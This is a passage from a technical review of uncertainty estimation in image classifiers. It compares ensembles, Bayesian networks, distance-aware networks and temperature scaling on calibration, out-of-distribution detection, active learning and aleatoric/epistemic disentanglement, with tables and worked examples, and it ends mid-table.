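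Starting from the same downloaded weights as the other methods helps the mean-field network. Its selective prediction is the worst in the table on CIFAR-10, where its prior is centred on zero, but second best on ImageNet. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues centred both the prior and the initial posterior on the downloaded weights, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.001 respectively, so the network begins as a good classifier with a little noise added. The prior therefore already contains what the weights learned from the ImageNet training images, and the likelihood counts the same images again. This double counting violates Bayes' rule and tends to make a posterior too narrow.

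Other methods have to change the network more. SNGP needs a new output layer and a limit on spectral norms, which the downloaded weights were not trained under, and it gets the same 20 epochs to adapt. Its last place in ImageNet selective prediction could reflect the short training as much as the method. The ImageNet columns are therefore most useful to someone who wants uncertainty estimates from one pretrained network, and are weaker evidence about how the methods compare when trained from scratch.

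### Same networks, different measure

An AUROC depends on both the method and the formula that converts the spread of the method's predictions into an uncertainty score. Hofman and colleagues changed only the formula, keeping the trained networks, seeds and test images the same. They compared the entropy decomposition with the variance decomposition, which corresponds to the Brier score, and with a decomposition derived from the zero-one loss, which counts errors.

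In the zero-one version, total uncertainty is one minus the highest averaged probability. Writing ŷ for the class that the averaged prediction favours, the epistemic term is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl(\max_k\theta^{(m)}_k-\theta^{(m)}_{\hat y}\Bigr)$$

The zero-one term is zero whenever every member predicts the same class. If two members estimate the probability that a mole is malignant as 0.95 and 0.55, the mutual information is 0.17 bits, but the zero-one term is zero. Members agree on the class for most images, including foreign ones, so this term can barely separate foreign images from the rest.

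The NINCO images show how much the formula matters:

| AUROC for detecting NINCO images | Entropy | Variance | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.870 | 0.758 | 0.809 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.780 |
| SNGP | 0.822 | 0.531 | 0.520 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.803 | 0.754 | 0.649 |

Laplace had a higher AUROC than the ensemble with entropy as the uncertainty measure but a lower one with variance. SNGP outperformed the mean-field network with entropy but did little better than chance with variance. On CIFAR-10, the two measures gave similar results for most methods, so testing only on that dataset would not have shown that the ranking depends on the measure. Entropy gave the highest AUROC in almost every comparison, which partly justifies its popularity.

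Hofman and colleagues describe the three measures as nearly interchangeable for selective prediction, which is true of the ensemble but less so of Laplace on ImageNet. There, the average error over all rejection rates is 8.43% with entropy and 7.77% with the zero-one measure, a difference as large as many of the gaps between methods in the main table.

The credal wrapper gives a stronger demonstration, reusing the ensemble's ten networks without further training. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class and forms the set of all class probability vectors within those limits. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in that set minus the lowest.

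If nine members give a mole a 0.9 probability of being malignant and one gives 0.5, the mutual information is only 0.06 bits, because one differing prediction hardly changes the average. The credal measure is 0.53 bits, and it would be the same if five members had given 0.5. Using this measure raised the same networks' AUROC for detecting near images from 0.783 to 0.800 on ImageNet and from 0.901 to 0.918 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10's far sets, the AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.952. The improvement on the ImageNet near set is almost three times the ensemble's advantage over a single network there.

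### Choosing which images to label

Epistemic uncertainty should be most useful in active learning, since it is supposed to measure the uncertainty that more data would reduce. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled images, added 1,000 in each of nine rounds and retrained the network each time. The score is test accuracy averaged over the rounds. They also ran the experiment on tabular data, including a synthetic five-class set.

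A single network scored 0.794 on CIFAR-10 with random sampling and 0.815 with margin sampling, which picks the images with the smallest gap in probability between the two most likely classes. On the synthetic set, it scored 0.875 with random sampling and 0.890 with margin sampling. The table gives the results for the other methods by the kind of uncertainty used to pick images.

| | CIFAR-10: epistemic | CIFAR-10: total | Synthetic table: epistemic | Synthetic table: total |
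|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.857 |
| DDU | 0.814 | – | 0.693 | 0.839 |
| DUQ | – | 0.824 | – | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.753 | 0.775 | 0.574 | 0.800 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.316 | 0.435 |
| SNGP | 0.739 | – | 0.649 | 0.667 |

The ensemble was clearly best on CIFAR-10, with a lead of 0.049 over a single network that chose images at random. About 0.02 of that lead came from better classification, since an ensemble that chose images at random already matched the single network with margin sampling, at about 0.815. The rest came from better choices of image. On the synthetic set, none of these methods beat a single network that chose at random. Epistemic uncertainty did worse than total uncertainty for every method tested with both on that set, often by a wide margin.

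This looks like the opposite of what Mukhoti and colleagues found on their ambiguous digits, where selection by softmax entropy failed and selection by density succeeded. Much of the difference comes from the pools, since nearly all the digits were ambiguous and few CIFAR-10 photographs are. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where a new label is informative. The value of separating the two kinds of uncertainty thus depends on how many inherently ambiguous images the pool contains. Selection by epistemic uncertainty also works badly when the estimate is poor, even if the principle behind it is sound.

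### Calibration when the images change

The probly image tables don't include calibration. A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues shaped later work on it. They compared a single network, with and without temperature scaling, against an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference confined to the last layer. Their image networks had 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to each test set at five intensities. The labels stay valid, so accuracy and calibration can still be measured on all 80 altered versions.

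Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as corruption grew. On clean images and under mild corruption, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. Under heavier corruption, the ensemble was the most accurate and the best calibrated on both data sets. Temperature scaling improved the single network's calibration, but the calibration error still rose sharply with corruption, and ensembles and dropout tended to do better. The last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary single network on corrupted images.

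Temperature scaling fails here because the temperature is the same for every input. After scaling, a network might be 90% confident and 90% accurate on clean photographs, but still assign 0.9 confidence to its predictions on blurred ones when only half are correct, because the temperature was fitted on clean validation images. In an ensemble, half the members might give 0.9 to one class on a blurred photograph and half to another, so the average falls to about 0.5. Disagreement therefore lowers confidence on images that the members classify unreliably, provided that they don't all make the same mistake.

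Ovadia and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that ten networks do better than one because they have more capacity. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better than the smaller ones under medium and heavy corruption. Ensembles improved up to 50 members, but five gave most of the gain.

Results on handwritten digits did not carry over to photographs. On MNIST, mean-field variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under heavy shift. The method was difficult to get working on ImageNet. The ranking of the other methods was mostly consistent across data sets, which makes MNIST the exception and weakens conclusions drawn from digits alone. Outside images, on 37 million records of advertisement clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no scaling. Seligmann and colleagues extended this kind of study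 to newer Bayesian methods in 2023.

Ovadia and colleagues did not test modern distance-aware networks. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) compared DUQ, SNGP, DDU and several related methods with dropout, deep ensembles and the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. They tested image classification under artificial corruption and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. For segmentation, they used corrupted street scenes and images from a driving simulator, where they could change the conditions gradually.

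Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how well the uncertainty score tracks the model's performance as the images shift, rather than how well probabilities match frequencies. Their definition suits distances and densities, which aren't probabilities. It also tests something that detection of out-of-distribution images doesn't, because a detector can succeed regardless of what the classifier predicts. For example, a feature density may fall steeply on photographs taken at dusk that the classifier still gets right, or stay high on images it gets wrong.

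The distance-aware methods detected out-of-distribution data well and scaled to segmentation, but the uncertainty estimates of many of them tracked performance poorly under distribution shift. In segmentation, only SNGP consistently did better than softmax entropy, and ensembles and dropout were better calibrated than most of the deterministic methods. Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the regularisation meant to preserve distances, and for some techniques found only a weak link with detection or calibration. This agrees with the ablation by Mukhoti and colleagues, in which spectral normalisation sometimes made no difference. The case for distance-aware networks therefore rests mainly on detection, and the results on the ImageNet near set cast doubt on that for DDU.

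### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether fitting a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble improves on both ordinary ensembles and single Bayesian networks. They trained each network 30 times from different starting points and assembled ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film-review sentences and a regression task on molecules. They gave each member a SWAG posterior, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a Laplace approximation made less Gaussian by a learned transformation. They tuned the prior variance or the learning rate for each network on validation data.

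These are the CIFAR-100 results for the plain ensemble and two of the Bayesian versions:

| Members | Plain: NLL | Plain: ECE | SWAG: NLL | SWAG: ECE | Laplace: NLL | Laplace: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.066 | 0.960 | 0.020 | 0.997 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.019 | 0.863 | 0.037 | 0.884 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.034 | 0.802 | 0.063 | 0.813 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.044 | 0.782 | 0.073 | 0.792 | 0.077 |
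| 20 | 0.755 | 0.049 | 0.772 | 0.079 | 0.779 | 0.082 |

With a single network, the Bayesian versions are clearly better. By five members, the plain ensemble has the lowest negative log-likelihood, and its lead grows as more members are added. The pattern is broadly the same on the other classification tasks, except on the molecule data, where some Bayesian ensembles keep a slight lead among the methods that start from already trained networks.

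Jordahn and colleagues checked several possible causes. More weight samples didn't help, since performance levelled off at 200. Weighting the ensemble members by their validation performance gave them almost equal weights. Shrinking all the Gaussians improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case, so the Gaussians were too wide for use in an ensemble.

Part of SWAG's advantage also came from the averaged weights at the centre of its Gaussian rather than from its spread. These weights can be used alone as an ordinary network. In 20-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two network sizes, the averaged weights alone gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.134 and an ECE of 0.005. Adding the Gaussians worsened these to 0.143 and 0.018, while the plain ensemble had 0.139 and 0.009.

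In the CIFAR-100 table, the calibration error of the SWAG and Laplace ensembles rises with every added member, even as the log-likelihood improves. This happens because the highest class probability in an average of vectors can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. An ensemble is therefore never more confident than its members are on average, but it is usually more accurate. A single SWAG network is 74.4% accurate, so if it were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would be 0.744, and an ensemble of such networks could be no more confident than that. The 20-member ensemble is 79.4% accurate, so it would be underconfident by at least 0.05. Its measured ECE is 0.079. Wu and Gales pointed out in 2021 that calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble.

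The plain networks are overconfident, with an ECE of 0.066. Averaging two of them happens to remove most of this overconfidence, lowering the ECE to the 0.019 in the table. Adding more members makes the ensemble underconfident too, though less so than the Bayesian versions.

With many members, Bayesian ensembles were still slightly better than plain ensembles at detecting out-of-distribution data, but their class probabilities on in-distribution data were worse. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a plain ensemble to anyone with the resources for ten or more members, and a last-layer method such as Laplace when memory is limited. They measured calibration only on clean test data. Networks become overconfident on corrupted images, so an ensemble that is underconfident on clean data might be better calibrated on corrupted data.

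### What a temperature can repair

Averaging the members of an ensemble softens all predictions, and softens them more where the members disagree. Temperature scaling can soften a single network's predictions uniformly with almost no extra computation, so anyone who compares an ensemble with an unscaled network would wrongly attribute both effects to ensembling. Conversely, a large ensemble may look badly calibrated only because its predictions need sharpening with a temperature below 1.

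The Brier score separates what a temperature can change from what it mostly can't. Ovadia and colleagues cite the decomposition

$$\text{Brier}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{resolution}+\text{reliability}$$

Here uncertainty depends only on how often each class occurs, resolution measures how well the predictions separate inputs with different class frequencies, and reliability is the calibration error, which is ideally zero. Suppose half of all moles are malignant, and a network divides them into two equal groups, one 80% malignant and the other 20%. Counting the squared error for one class, the uncertainty is 0.25 and the resolution is 0.09. If the network predicts 0.95 and 0.05 for the two groups, its reliability term is 0.0225 and its score is 0.1825. Perfect temperature scaling would lower the score to 0.16. A better classifier whose groups are 90% and 10% malignant would score 0.09 once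 calibrated, which the first network cannot reach at any temperature.

Jordahn and colleagues' supplementary results allow a rough estimate of how much of an ensemble's advantage this low-compute softening can provide. The researchers applied the reshaped last-layer Laplace approximation to networks with batch normalisation. This changed the networks' confidence but not their accuracy, so it can stand in for temperature scaling, although it adjusts confidence differently depending on each input's features.

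| | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Single network | 94.7% | 0.185 | 0.023 |
| Single network, softened | 94.7% | 0.169 | 0.008 |
| Five-member ensemble | 95.7% | 0.134 | 0.005 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| Single network | 76.0% | 0.949 | 0.082 |
| Single network, softened | 76.0% | 0.886 | 0.019 |
| Five-member ensemble | 80.0% | 0.719 | 0.019 |

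The softened network closes most of the gap in ECE on CIFAR-10 and all of it on CIFAR-100, but only about 30% of the gap in log-likelihood. On clean images, then, better classification is a good reason to spend extra compute on an ensemble, but low calibration error is a poor one.

The comparison changes under distribution shift, because a temperature fitted on clean images no longer calibrates the network correctly. Ovadia and colleagues scaled the single network but not the ensemble, so some of the ensemble's advantage under heavy corruption may come from a general underconfidence that happens to suit corrupted images. Fitting a temperature to every method on clean validation data before corrupting the test images would separate this effect from that of disagreement among the ensemble's members.

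Temperature scaling can also change how a network ranks inputs by uncertainty, even though it never changes the predicted class. In a task with 1,000 classes, suppose that one image has two classes tied far ahead of the rest, so its entropy is about 1 bit at any moderate temperature. In another image, one class leads each of the other 999 by 10 units in the logits. At a temperature of 1, the second image has an entropy of 0.69 bits and ranks as more certain than the first. At a temperature of 1.5, its entropy rises to 6.6 bits because the other 999 classes together have more probability than the leading class, and the order reverses.

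Effects like this can explain why the temperature-scaled network in the probly table has worse selective prediction on ImageNet than the unscaled one (0.914 against 0.927) but detects foreign images better. On ImageNet's far set, it closes more than half of the gap between the unscaled network and the ensemble. On the near set, it beats the ensemble's mutual information, 0.788 against 0.783, even though it returns only one class probability vector per image and so has no second-order distribution. On CIFAR-10's near set, it closes less than a tenth of the gap. Ovadia and colleagues also found that temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on house numbers.

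## Human label disagreement and the meaning of the reported numbers

AUROC and selective prediction test whether uncertainty scores rank inputs usefully, but a user with one difficult input also needs to know why the model is uncertain. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, describe two photographs that a classifier can't classify. One clearly shows an unfamiliar kind of object, which a person or a better model might recognise. In the other, something hides the object, so only a new photograph would help. To choose between asking an expert and taking another picture, the user needs epistemic uncertainty to be high only for the unfamiliar object and aleatoric uncertainty to be high only for the hidden one.

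### Annotators as a reference

The true aleatoric uncertainty of a photograph is unknown, but disagreement among its annotators can serve as a reference for it. If eight of ten annotators say "cat" and two say "dog", the entropy of their answers is 0.72 bits. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) used such entropies as the reference for aleatoric uncertainty. The labels came from ImageNet-ReaL and CIFAR-10H, which add the answers of several annotators to evaluation images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

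Human label disagreement is an imperfect reference because it can reflect the annotators' lack of knowledge rather than ambiguity in the image. For example, annotators may disagree about which of two breeds a dog is, even though a breeder could tell from the same photograph.

The benchmark covers 19 methods and 13 tasks. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, Laplace, SNGP and evidential deep learning, give a second-order distribution. For ImageNet, every method started from the same pretrained 50-layer residual network and was trained for 50 more epochs. For CIFAR-10, the networks were trained from scratch. DUQ had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so it has results only for CIFAR-10.

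### Two numbers that move together

Mucsányi and colleagues first measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy decomposition. Rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve second-order methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. An image with a high aleatoric number will therefore nearly always have a high epistemic number too.

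Part of this follows from the softmax function. Suppose two ensemble members always differ by 2 in the logit for malignancy. For a clear case, with logits of 3 and 5, the aleatoric part is 0.17 bits and the epistemic part is 0.013 bits. For a borderline case, with logits of −1 and 1, the aleatoric part is 0.84 bits and the epistemic part is 0.16 bits. The epistemic part is about twelve times larger in the borderline case, although the logits differ by the same amount.

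Some of the correlation also comes from the data. ImageNet has fewer training images in the regions where annotators disagree, so networks have more epistemic uncertainty about ambiguous images. To estimate this share, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the annotators' entropy with each model's epistemic term and got at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the rest to the decomposition formulas. The 0.45 is probably too low, because entropies computed from a few annotators are noisy, which weakens the correlation. By the usual correction, though, noise would have to make up about two thirds of the variation in the annotators' entropy to reduce a true correlation of 0.78 to 0.45.

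The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was much lower, at 0.15, when they came from different parts of the network. The aleatoric estimate was the softmax entropy of a plain network. The epistemic estimate was a Mahalanobis score, which measures an input's distance from the nearest class mean in several layers, scaled by the spread of the features. DDU similarly uses an entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and a density for epistemic uncertainty.

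### Detection, label noise and calibration

A low correlation is not enough, since random numbers would have one too. The Mahalanobis score must also detect unfamiliar inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on an equal mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and photographs with artificial corruption at the second of five levels, which lowers accuracy by 27%. The score was the best detector of the corrupted photographs, but it had an advantage because the small model that weights the layers was trained on corruptions of exactly this strength. At level three, shallow and deep ensembles overtook it, and at levels four and five it fell below the plain network. DDU, which had no such training, was the worst detector at level two, with an AUROC of 0.675.

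On the same test, the aleatoric part of the decomposition almost always detected corrupted images better than the epistemic part. The epistemic part was surprisingly good at predicting which images annotators disagree about. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as another effect of the high correlation. The choice of test may also contribute, because blur and noise destroy information as well as making an image unusual, so a score for aleatoric uncertainty should rise on a blurred photograph.

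No method predicted annotator disagreement well. On ImageNet, almost all of them had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the annotators' labels. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with this entropy, as an epistemic score should be.

The calibration results favour simple methods. On ImageNet, Laplace and temperature scaling, which both use held-out data to adjust the probabilities, had far lower calibration error than the plain network, although they were no better at ranking its errors. Under the mildest corruption, calibration held up on ImageNet but got much worse on CIFAR-10 for some methods, including the plain network.

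The methods also ranked differently on the two data sets. The rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was below 0.5 for nine of the 13 tasks. It was 0.66 for calibration error, 0.37 for detecting corrupted images and 0.01 for predicting annotator disagreement. Some of this difference must come from the set-up, since the ImageNet networks were pretrained and the two sets of annotator labels came from different procedures. Still, the CIFAR-10 results give little reason to expect the same order on a larger problem.

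### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

de Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove failure. If ambiguous images really are the ones that the network knows least about, accurate estimates must be correlated as well. They also point out that checking each estimate separately is too lenient, because total uncertainty rises with both kinds and would pass both checks without separating anything.

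They propose to change one kind of uncertainty and hold the other fixed. In one experiment, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other, they randomised between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. They then correlated the average estimates with the loss of accuracy. With u_a and u_e for the estimates and U_a and U_e for the accuracy lost to label noise and to lack of data, their error measure is

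$$\mathrm{UDE}=\tfrac14\bigl(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\bigr)$$

Each estimate should vary with its own kind of uncertainty (the first two terms) and not with the other kind (the last two). The table shows the results for ensembles with the entropy decomposition. A value of 0 is ideal.

| | ImageNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
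|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part fails to follow label noise | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Epistemic part fails to follow lack of data | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.266 |
| Aleatoric part reacts to lack of data | 0.947 | 0.902 | above 0.9 |
| Epistemic part reacts to label noise | 0.015 | 0.312 | above 0.9 |
| Overall error | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic part behaved as its name implies, but the aleatoric part did not, because it changed almost in step with the amount of training data. With pretrained networks, each part reacted strongly to both kinds of change. De Jong and colleagues suspect that pretraining affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues. That is plausible, but pretraining can't explain their CIFAR-10 results, where the correlations were just as high with networks trained from scratch.

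The two studies are compatible, because de Jong and colleagues average over a whole test set and Mucsányi and colleagues compare individual images. The average epistemic number can change correctly with more data even if the same images have the highest values of both numbers within one test set. The comparison between individual images is the relevant one for a user with a single photograph, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good averages don't guarantee separation for individual inputs.

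The studies also differ on the direction of the aleatoric error. In de Jong and colleagues' experiments, the aleatoric estimate rose with more data. When Mucsányi and colleagues trained ensembles on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10, the estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.103 to 0.084, and the epistemic part fell from 0.161 to 0.062 to 0.037. The difference probably comes from training length. De Jong and colleagues ran more epochs on smaller training sets, and long training on few images tends to make a network overconfident, which lowers its entropy. If so, an ensemble's aleatoric estimate, which is meant to measure noise in the data, also depends on how long the ensemble was trained.

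An earlier comparison, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022), also found that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty interact. It rated ensembles best at separating the two and reported that Flipout, a form of variational inference, gave no epistemic uncertainty. In the newer comparison, Flipout had the lowest average error over four data sets, 0.363 against 0.434 for ensembles, so the ranking of methods is evidently not stable yet.

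### Objections to the entropy decomposition

There are also theoretical objections to the formulas. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that uncertainty measures should have and argue that entropy and mutual information lack several of them.

Their main example is a learner who knows nothing about the probability θ that a mole is malignant, which is usually expressed as a uniform distribution over θ from 0 to 1. Total entropy is then 1 bit, of which the decomposition assigns 0.72 to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 to epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner who is sure that θ is either 0 or 1 and gives each a probability of one half. This learner knows that the label contains no noise, and so is not completely ignorant. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that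 mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. SNGP's unfamiliar mole, with 0.86 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.14 of epistemic, is an example of the same problem.

The arithmetic is right if the uniform distribution means that all values of θ are equally common. Learning the true value would then leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average. The dispute is about whether the distribution means that or only that we know nothing about θ.

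Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A completely ignorant learner should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have a maximum of 1 bit, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the labels are noisy. They suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the noise.

Two of their other objections are weaker. They are wrong that mutual information can fall when a distribution spreads out around the same mean. The mean fixes the total entropy, and spreading out can only lower the members' average entropy, because entropy is concave. Their example changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the claim. They also object that mutual information changes when a distribution shifts without changing its spread. Whether that is a fault depends on the user's loss, because log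 loss penalises the same error more heavily near 0 or 1.

Their experiments are more troubling for comparisons between families. They trained an ensemble of ten networks and a Laplace approximation to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested both on shapes ever closer to a square, which is fully ambiguous between the two classes. The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty rose, as it should. The Laplace approximation's uncertainty rose mostly in the epistemic part, while its aleatoric part barely changed. On random polygons, which neither model had seen, almost only the epistemic part rose for Laplace, while both parts rose for the ensemble. Laplace's total uncertainty there was about five times higher. One family can therefore assign mostly aleatoric uncertainty to a shape while another assigns mostly epistemic uncertainty to the same shape.

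### What mutual information estimates

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that two words can't cover all the quantities researchers have in mind. Authors have used "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the members' average entropy and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, all of which can differ.

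Like Hofman and colleagues, they define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The reducible part is the expected drop in this loss after the learner collects more data. It depends on which data the learner collects and how it learns from them, so it is not a property of the input alone.

From this point of view, mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run reduction in entropy, and it can be a poor one. For a learner with a uniform belief about a coin's probability of heads, the entropy of the next toss is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The true reduction is zero if the coin is fair, because the entropy stays at 1 bit however many tosses the learner sees, and 1 bit if the coin has two heads. The 0.28 bits is correct only as an average over all the coins the learner considers possible. In simulations of this kind with exact Bayesian updating,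 Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the estimate was often far off with few observations and became accurate as observations accumulated.

Mutual information works in active learning even though it can be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction. In their set-ups, plain entropy estimated that reduction better but chose worse examples to label. Their explanation is that mutual information approximates fairly well how much one would learn about the model's parameters from one more label. Active learning adds labels a few at a time, so this short-run gain is what matters. They don't claim that the explanation holds generally.

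The critique applies to interpreting 0.28 bits as the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove, but it does not affect the ranking of inputs.

### Other measures, and sets in place of distributions

One reply is to keep the second-order distribution and change the measure. The variance measure of Sale and colleagues doesn't change when a distribution shifts, which answers one of the objections. But for the uniform distribution over θ, it gives an aleatoric part of 1/3 and an epistemic part of 1/6, so it still attributes two thirds of the learner's ignorance to noise.

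Its practical advantage is that it gives a separate number for each class. Sale and colleagues show a scan of a cancer patient for which an ensemble had low uncertainty about melanoma but high aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask its experts to label more cases of only those two diseases. This is one example, and on ordinary detection tasks the measure scored about the same as mutual information.

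A more radical reply replaces the distribution with a set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat an example of a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a rough guess because she has little data. In the second case she could say "between 5% and 60%" without claiming that any value in that range is more likely than another. Such a set of class probability vectors is called a credal set. Complete ignorance is then represented by the set of all vectors, which does not imply that they are all equally common.

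Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two representations on identical predictions. They treated the predictions of each model's members either as an equally weighted distribution or, like the credal wrapper, as a set bounded by the lowest and highest probabilities for each class. They did this for six kinds of model, including variational inference, dropout and deep ensembles, and used three measures of epistemic uncertainty for each representation.

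The measures for the distribution were mutual information, variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the members would have to move to reach the same vector. The measures for the set were the credal wrapper's entropy gap, the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision. The Hartley measure depends on how much probability the set leaves undecided within each group of classes. Maximum mean imprecision is the widest range of probability the set allows for any group. With two classes, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the probability interval, so nine members at 0.9 and one at 0.5 give 0.4.

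The table shows averages over the six kinds of model, with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve in the first column and AUROC in the others.

| | CIFAR-10: selective prediction | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against clothing | Ships against foreign ship photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distribution** | | | | |
| Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Variance | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
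| Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| **Set** | | | | |
| Entropy gap | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.886 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.877 |

Neither sets nor distributions were better overall. The Hartley measure, which is set-based, was best at detecting out-of-distribution images, and the Wasserstein distance between distributions was narrowly best for selective prediction. On house numbers, replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein distance raised the AUROC by 0.051, and switching from there to the best set-based measure added only 0.013. The choice of measure thus mattered more than the choice between sets and distributions, and Hofman and colleagues found much the same when they swapped measures on ImageNet.

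The Hartley measure is also impractical for many classes because it needs a calculation for every subset of them, which means 1,024 subsets for ten classes and an infeasible 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for ImageNet. Sets can represent ignorance more clearly, but a set built from the extremes of a few members' predictions captures complete ignorance no better than the members do. If five networks agree on 0.95, the set is a single point.

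### Reading each family's output

Of the three methods, a Bayesian neural network gives the number with the most exact meaning. A mutual information of 0.46 bits means that, if the prior and the network design are right, learning the true weights would lower the expected entropy of the label by 0.46 bits. The one-weight mole classifier gives this value for a new mole at x = 3, after training on one malignant mole at x = 1, when its weight can be −2, 0 or 2. If the weight could only be −0.5, 0 or 0.5, the same data would give 0.20 bits. A doctor who sees either number can't tell how much of it comes from the prior, and in a real network the approximation to the posterior also changes the number.

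A deep ensemble's disagreement is the easiest to explain. In the earlier five-member example, four networks call the mole malignant and one doesn't, and anyone can look at the dissenting network's prediction. The count describes how predictions vary when someone repeats the training with new random starts, not the probability of anything in the patient. It is also coarse, because if 80% of all random starts led to "malignant", all five networks would agree about a third of the time. Networks with a shared bias would also agree, even with little evidence for their prediction.

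When a distance-aware network outputs only a score, that score has no natural scale. A log density of −325 means nothing to a user without other densities to compare it with, and Mucsányi and colleagues note that DDU's density term is usually so much larger than its entropy that their sum isn't useful. A developer can partly fix this by reporting a rank, such as "farther from the training data than 99% of familiar moles". The rank is clear, but it describes how unusual the input is, not how wrong the class probabilities may be.

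Unlike the other families, these methods show which class is nearest. DUQ and DDU can show that a mole lies closest to the malignant examples and how far away it is. DDU also comes closest to answering the user's two questions separately, although it can't show whether an unfamiliar mole is also ambiguous.

Yoon and Kim argue that the lack of an explicit distribution limits the second-order interpretation of distance-aware methods. This is correct for DUQ and DDU, since we can't tell from a density whether the probability of malignancy might be 0.6 or 0.9, but it doesn't apply to SNGP and DUE.

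The claim also assumes that an explicit distribution makes uncertainty interpretable, and the evidence for that is poor. On ImageNet, all twelve second-order methods, including SNGP, gave aleatoric and epistemic numbers that mostly rose and fell together. Yoon and Kim's alternative predicts a mixture of Dirichlet distributions with parameters given names such as "shared evidence" and "advocacy strength". They describe this structure as a bias built into the model, without direct supervision of the roles. The names therefore reflect what the designers intended, and the training labels can't confirm that the parameters play those roles.

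## Running costs and studies in applied fields

The three families also differ in how much computation they need. A method can add computation to training, which happens once, or to every prediction. Extra computation per prediction matters little for a clinic that classifies a few thousand moles a year, but for a car that classifies every camera frame it matters far more than extra training.

### Storage and passes for one network

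ResNet-50, the 50-layer residual network in the ImageNet experiments, has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 102 MB at 32 bits each. Its last layer turns 2,048 features into scores for 1,000 classes. The table shows what each method needs for this network, and the last column gives the memory needed beyond the 102 MB.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Passes per image | Extra memory |
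|---|---|---|---|---|
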